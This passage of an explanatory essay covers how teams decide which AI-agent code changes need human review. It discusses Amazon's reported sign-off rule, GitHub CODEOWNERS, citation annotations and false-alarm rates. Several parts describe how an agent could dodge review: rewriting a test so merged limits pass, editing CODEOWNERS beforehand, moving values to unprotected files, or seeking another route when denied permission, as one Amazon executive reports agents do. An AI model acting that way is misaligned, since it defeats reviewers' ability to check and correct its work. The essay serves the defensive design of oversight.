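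Software could enforce some parts of the rule. If the agent can't edit the test that changes the SNAP limit and checks that the school-lunch limit stays the same, it can't combine the two limits and then rewrite the test so that it passes. A script could also list every changed line that has a legal citation and reject the work if the agent's reply leaves any of those lines out. Neither control checks whether the agent understood the law it cited.

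## Deciding which changes need a person: Amazon's sign-off rule and code ownership files

Only someone who knows a law can judge whether an agent understood it, and few teams have enough people with that knowledge to read every change. A review trigger is a rule that sends certain changes to a named person or check before the project accepts them. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was introducing such a rule for changes made with the help of AI, but Amazon denies this.

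### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March. One on 2 March showed customers wrong delivery times and reportedly led to about 120,000 lost orders, and one on 5 March to another 6.3 million, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The 5 March outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

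The Financial Times then saw a briefing note for a 10 March meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits that detail to the Financial Times, and Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credits it to CNBC.

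Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

Amazon replied with a public statement on 11 March, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). The statement said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

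Amazon had already disputed a Financial Times story in February about an interruption to one of its cloud services the previous December. It blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, but also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. GeekWire covered a further disagreement over whether there had been a second incident.

Internal documents described a different kind of rule for the shopping site. For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 critical systems, such as ordering and payments, would need extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. Both accounts can be true, because the 90-day rule depends on which system a change affects, regardless of which person or AI tool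 wrote it. It is unclear from the public evidence whether Amazon planned an AI-specific rule and dropped it, or never planned one.

Amazon still encourages its engineers to use AI. A memo it published in October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), urges them to learn the tools as soon as possible. But it calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", and warns against making them targets. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the revised guidance also tells employees to recognize when AI doesn't help.

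### Triggering on who wrote the code

A sign-off rule triggered only by AI-written code would not have covered the wiki incident, because the AI tool only gave advice. A rule triggered by AI-assisted changes could have covered it, but only if the engineer had disclosed the advice. Some coding agents add a line to each commit naming themselves as co-author, but there is no such line when an engineer asks an agent a question and then types the change.

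Authorship is also a poor guide to which changes affect load-bearing code. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week, and 20 of them touch load-bearing code. Agents help with 800 changes, including 16 of those 20. If every agent-assisted change needs sign-off, reviewers get 800 changes, only 2 percent of which touch load-bearing code, and they don't see the four that people wrote alone. As agents help with more changes, reviewers get closer to having to check everything.

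The advantage of the sign-off rule is that a team can adopt it in a day, without first finding the code whose meaning is fixed by law, policy or safety analysis. That could make it a reasonable temporary measure for a new tool whose failures nobody understands yet.

### Triggering on the file

GitHub, a website that hosts many projects' repositories, lets a team assign owners to files. The team adds a text file called CODEOWNERS, in which each line gives a path and the people responsible for it:

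```
*                     @web-team
/benefits/            @benefits-policy
/.github/CODEOWNERS   @benefits-policy
```

When a pull request changes a file in `/benefits/`, GitHub requests a review from the benefits team. The review is optional unless an administrator protects the main branch (the copy of the code that pull requests merge into) and turns on the setting that requires approval from code owners. With that setting on, GitHub blocks the merge until an owner approves the change, although administrators may be able to bypass the rule, depending on the settings.

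If several lines in CODEOWNERS match a file, GitHub uses only the last. If an agent added `*.py @web-team` at the bottom, the web team would replace the benefits team as owner of every Python file in `/benefits/`. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that the change will merge into, so an agent can't avoid a review by editing CODEOWNERS in the same pull request. It could avoid one by editing CODEOWNERS in an earlier pull request, so the third line gives that file an owner too.

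One owner's approval is enough, even if a line in the code ownership file lists several. If a team lists a SNAP specialist and a school-meals specialist together, either can approve a merger of the two limits without the other seeing it. An agent could also add the merger after a specialist has approved the rest of the pull request, unless the project has set GitHub to cancel approvals when new commits arrive.

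Assigning owners by path works best when legal values have their own folder, as they do in PolicyEngine. If the limits are in the same file as the page layout, the benefits team has to approve every font change. If an agent moves the limits to `/shared/constants.py`, the benefits team will review the move because it deletes lines from a file the team owns. But the web team will review later changes to the limits.

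### Triggering on the annotation or the edit

A trigger can instead depend on provenance annotations. A script takes each line that the diff changes or deletes, checks whether the old version had an annotation, and sends the change to whoever is responsible for the governing source. It has to check the old version because an agent may have deleted the annotation.

Checking only the annotated lines isn't enough. An agent could leave both limits and their citations alone but change the function that uses one of them:

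```
- return income <= FREE_LUNCH_LIMIT * poverty_line(family_size)
+ return income <= SNAP_GROSS_LIMIT * poverty_line(family_size)
```

Free lunches now depend on the SNAP limit, although no annotated line has changed, so the script also needs to flag any change that adds or removes a use of an annotated constant.

The fourth design is based on the kind of edit. A script compares the structure of the old and new code and flags an altered number, a renamed legal term, or a removed check or citation. This can protect values that nobody has annotated, though the team has to supply a list of legal terms such as "household" and "family". It will also flag many harmless edits, because agents often rename variables.

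The merger of the two food-programme limits tests all four designs, since it changes neither the program's output nor any number's value:

| Trigger | Catches the merger if | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The agent's involvement is on record | AI helped with the change |
| File path | The limits are in a file that the benefits team owns | The change affects benefits code |
| Annotation | At least one limit has a citation | Which statute governs each cited limit |
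| Kind of edit | The script counts numbers that disappear, as well as new ones | Two constants became one |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. A senior engineer who is told only that AI helped write a change will see a tidy diff, and may not know either statute, even if they know the software well.

A team can combine the designs by using the kind of edit to detect a merger of limits that nobody has annotated, the file path to choose the reviewer, and any annotations to show the reviewer what to read. The reviewer might get this message: "This change replaces two limits with one. 7 U.S.C. 2014 governs the first and 42 U.S.C. 1758 the second. Should they share a value?"

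The agent should also be told why it can't make a change. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says an agent that lacks permission for an action often looks for another way to reach the same goal. He says he has had much better results from telling agents why they can't do something. For example, an agent that knows only that it can't edit `/benefits/` might put a new limit in an unprotected folder. Telling it that two statutes set the limits gives it a reason to leave them alone.

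### Sixty-seven flags for eighteen changes

Any trigger broad enough to catch unannotated values will raise false alarms. Take the same team, with 1,000 changes a week and 20 that touch load-bearing code. Suppose its detector catches 90 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980:

20 × 0.90 = 18 correct flags
980 × 0.05 = 49 false alarms
18 + 49 = 67 flags in total.

The detector misses two of the changes that matter, and only 27 percent of the changes it flags matter. That share is low because the 5 percent error rate applies to 49 times as many changes as the 90 percent detection rate does.

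Even the 18 correctly flagged changes will mostly be good ones, such as updating a limit after Congress amends it. If one in ten of those 18 contains a mistake, reviewers read 67 changes a week to find about two errors.

The false-alarm rate has a large effect on their workload. If each review takes ten minutes and everything else stays the same, the week looks like this:

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Share that matter | Review time |
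|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 64% | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 67 | 27% | 11 hours 10 minutes |
| 10% | 116 | 16% | 19 hours 20 minutes |

The detector misses two changes in every row. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, a reviewer who opens a flagged change will probably find load-bearing code in it. At 10 percent, about five in six flags are false, so a reviewer who approves a flagged change without reading it will usually be right.

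Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares this to a hospital, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones, and eventually someone misses a real emergency. He gives no measurements, so the speed of the decline is unknown.

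A more sensitive detector can therefore lead to less protection. Suppose the detector raises 67 flags a week, 18 of them for important changes, and reviewers properly examine 90 percent of the flags. They cover about 16 important changes. The team then adjusts the detector to catch 95 percent of important changes, or 19, but this doubles the false-alarm rate to 10 percent. If the extra work lowers the share of flags that reviewers properly examine to 85 percent, they still cover about 16 important changes. If the share falls further, they cover fewer than before.

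Another agent could first check each flag for a governing source and close the flag if it could establish that there was none. If it closed 80 percent of the false alarms and wrongly closed one of the 18 correct flags, people would have 27 changes to read instead of 67. The team would miss three load-bearing changes a week instead of two, but reviewers would have more time for the other 17.

### What developers want from review tools

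Developers at Microsoft asked for warnings that come before review. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 860 of them about where they did and didn't want AI's help. Models from three companies sorted the answers into themes, which two researchers checked. The team used these themes to derive 22 AI systems that the developers wanted built.

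The developers mostly wanted help checking code while they were writing or changing it, because AI was producing code faster than they could verify it. For load-bearing code, that means running the detector while the agent is still working. If the agent is about to merge two limits and learns that a different statute governs each one, it can drop the edit, and no reviewer has to see it.

They also placed four conditions on such systems: clear limits on what the AI may decide, a record of where its output came from, signals of how uncertain it is, and no more access than it needs. A provenance annotation helps with the record by showing where a rule came from, but developers may also want to know which agent wrote the code.

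The survey dates from July 2025, when agents were much weaker, and it records what people at one company said they wanted, not what they would use. But the developers wanted to keep some tasks for themselves even when they thought AI could plausibly do them. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to change this.

Public discussion of code review is more divided. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to classify 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how agents affect review. They argue that the team, rather than AI, determines whether software gets better or worse, through its reviewers' expertise and the way it organizes review. This fits the case of the merged limits, where the outcome depends on whether the change reaches someone who knows the two statutes.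 The theory still needs testing, because its sources are opinions and some come from companies that sell review tools.

Agarwal and colleagues also studied GitHub pull requests and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share was approaching the rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent. However, for 40 percent of the agents' pull requests, the only person who reviewed the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5 percent for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

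A rule that requires human review also needs to specify who can approve the change. If a developer tells an agent to remove duplication and then approves the merged limits, a person has reviewed the change, but that person had already decided that the duplication should go. The rule should require approval from someone other than the developer who requested the change.

### Whether people should review code at all

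In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He first claims that agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining the code to colleagues. An agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of every function, while a person usually reads the diff. He also cites earlier research at Microsoft that found human reviewers rarely catch deep errors.

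His second claim is that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. Agents produce more than people can read, and their code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so reviewers approve it because the tests pass. His third is that developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and changes can wait a day or more for a response. He proposes that an independent agent review each change and involve a person only when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a stated risk threshold.

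Monperrus offers no new experiment. Part of his evidence is that agents solve more than 80 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, which grades patches by running tests. Tests can all pass after an agent merges two legal limits, so that score is weak evidence of whether a reviewing agent would object to the change.

He makes exceptions for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. In his conclusion he adds changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The merged limits are a clear example of this last kind if the reviewing agent has only the repository and nothing in it cites the statutes.

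But the agent can't recognize that the exception applies. Monperrus lists refactoring among the routine changes that an agent can approve alone, and the merger looks like ordinary refactoring. The agent won't report uncertainty about a statute it doesn't know exists. Monperrus suggests requiring several agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree. That helps when one model overlooks something in the code, but if none of them knows about the two statutes, they could all approve the merger. So the decision to involve a person has to follow a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as one based on file ownership or an annotation.

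The exception is also narrowed by the fact that statutes are public. If a team attaches 7 U.S.C. 2014 and 42 U.S.C. 1758 to the two limits, the agent has the requirement and may reject the merger more reliably than an engineer tired from reviewing dozens of flags that week. A human reviewer who doesn't know the statutes is no more likely to catch the problem than an agent without them. People are still needed where the requirement isn't written down, such as an unrecorded company policy on who must approve a purchase, or where the text is unclear and someone with authority has to choose a reading.

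Accountability is a separate reason to involve a person. Brandwine shares Monperrus's doubts about repeated human approvals, but he still wants a person to be responsible for what an agent does. Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs record both the agent and the employee it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible, and the logs make that person easy to find. But a wrong income limit may go unnoticed for years, and by then that person may have left the company.
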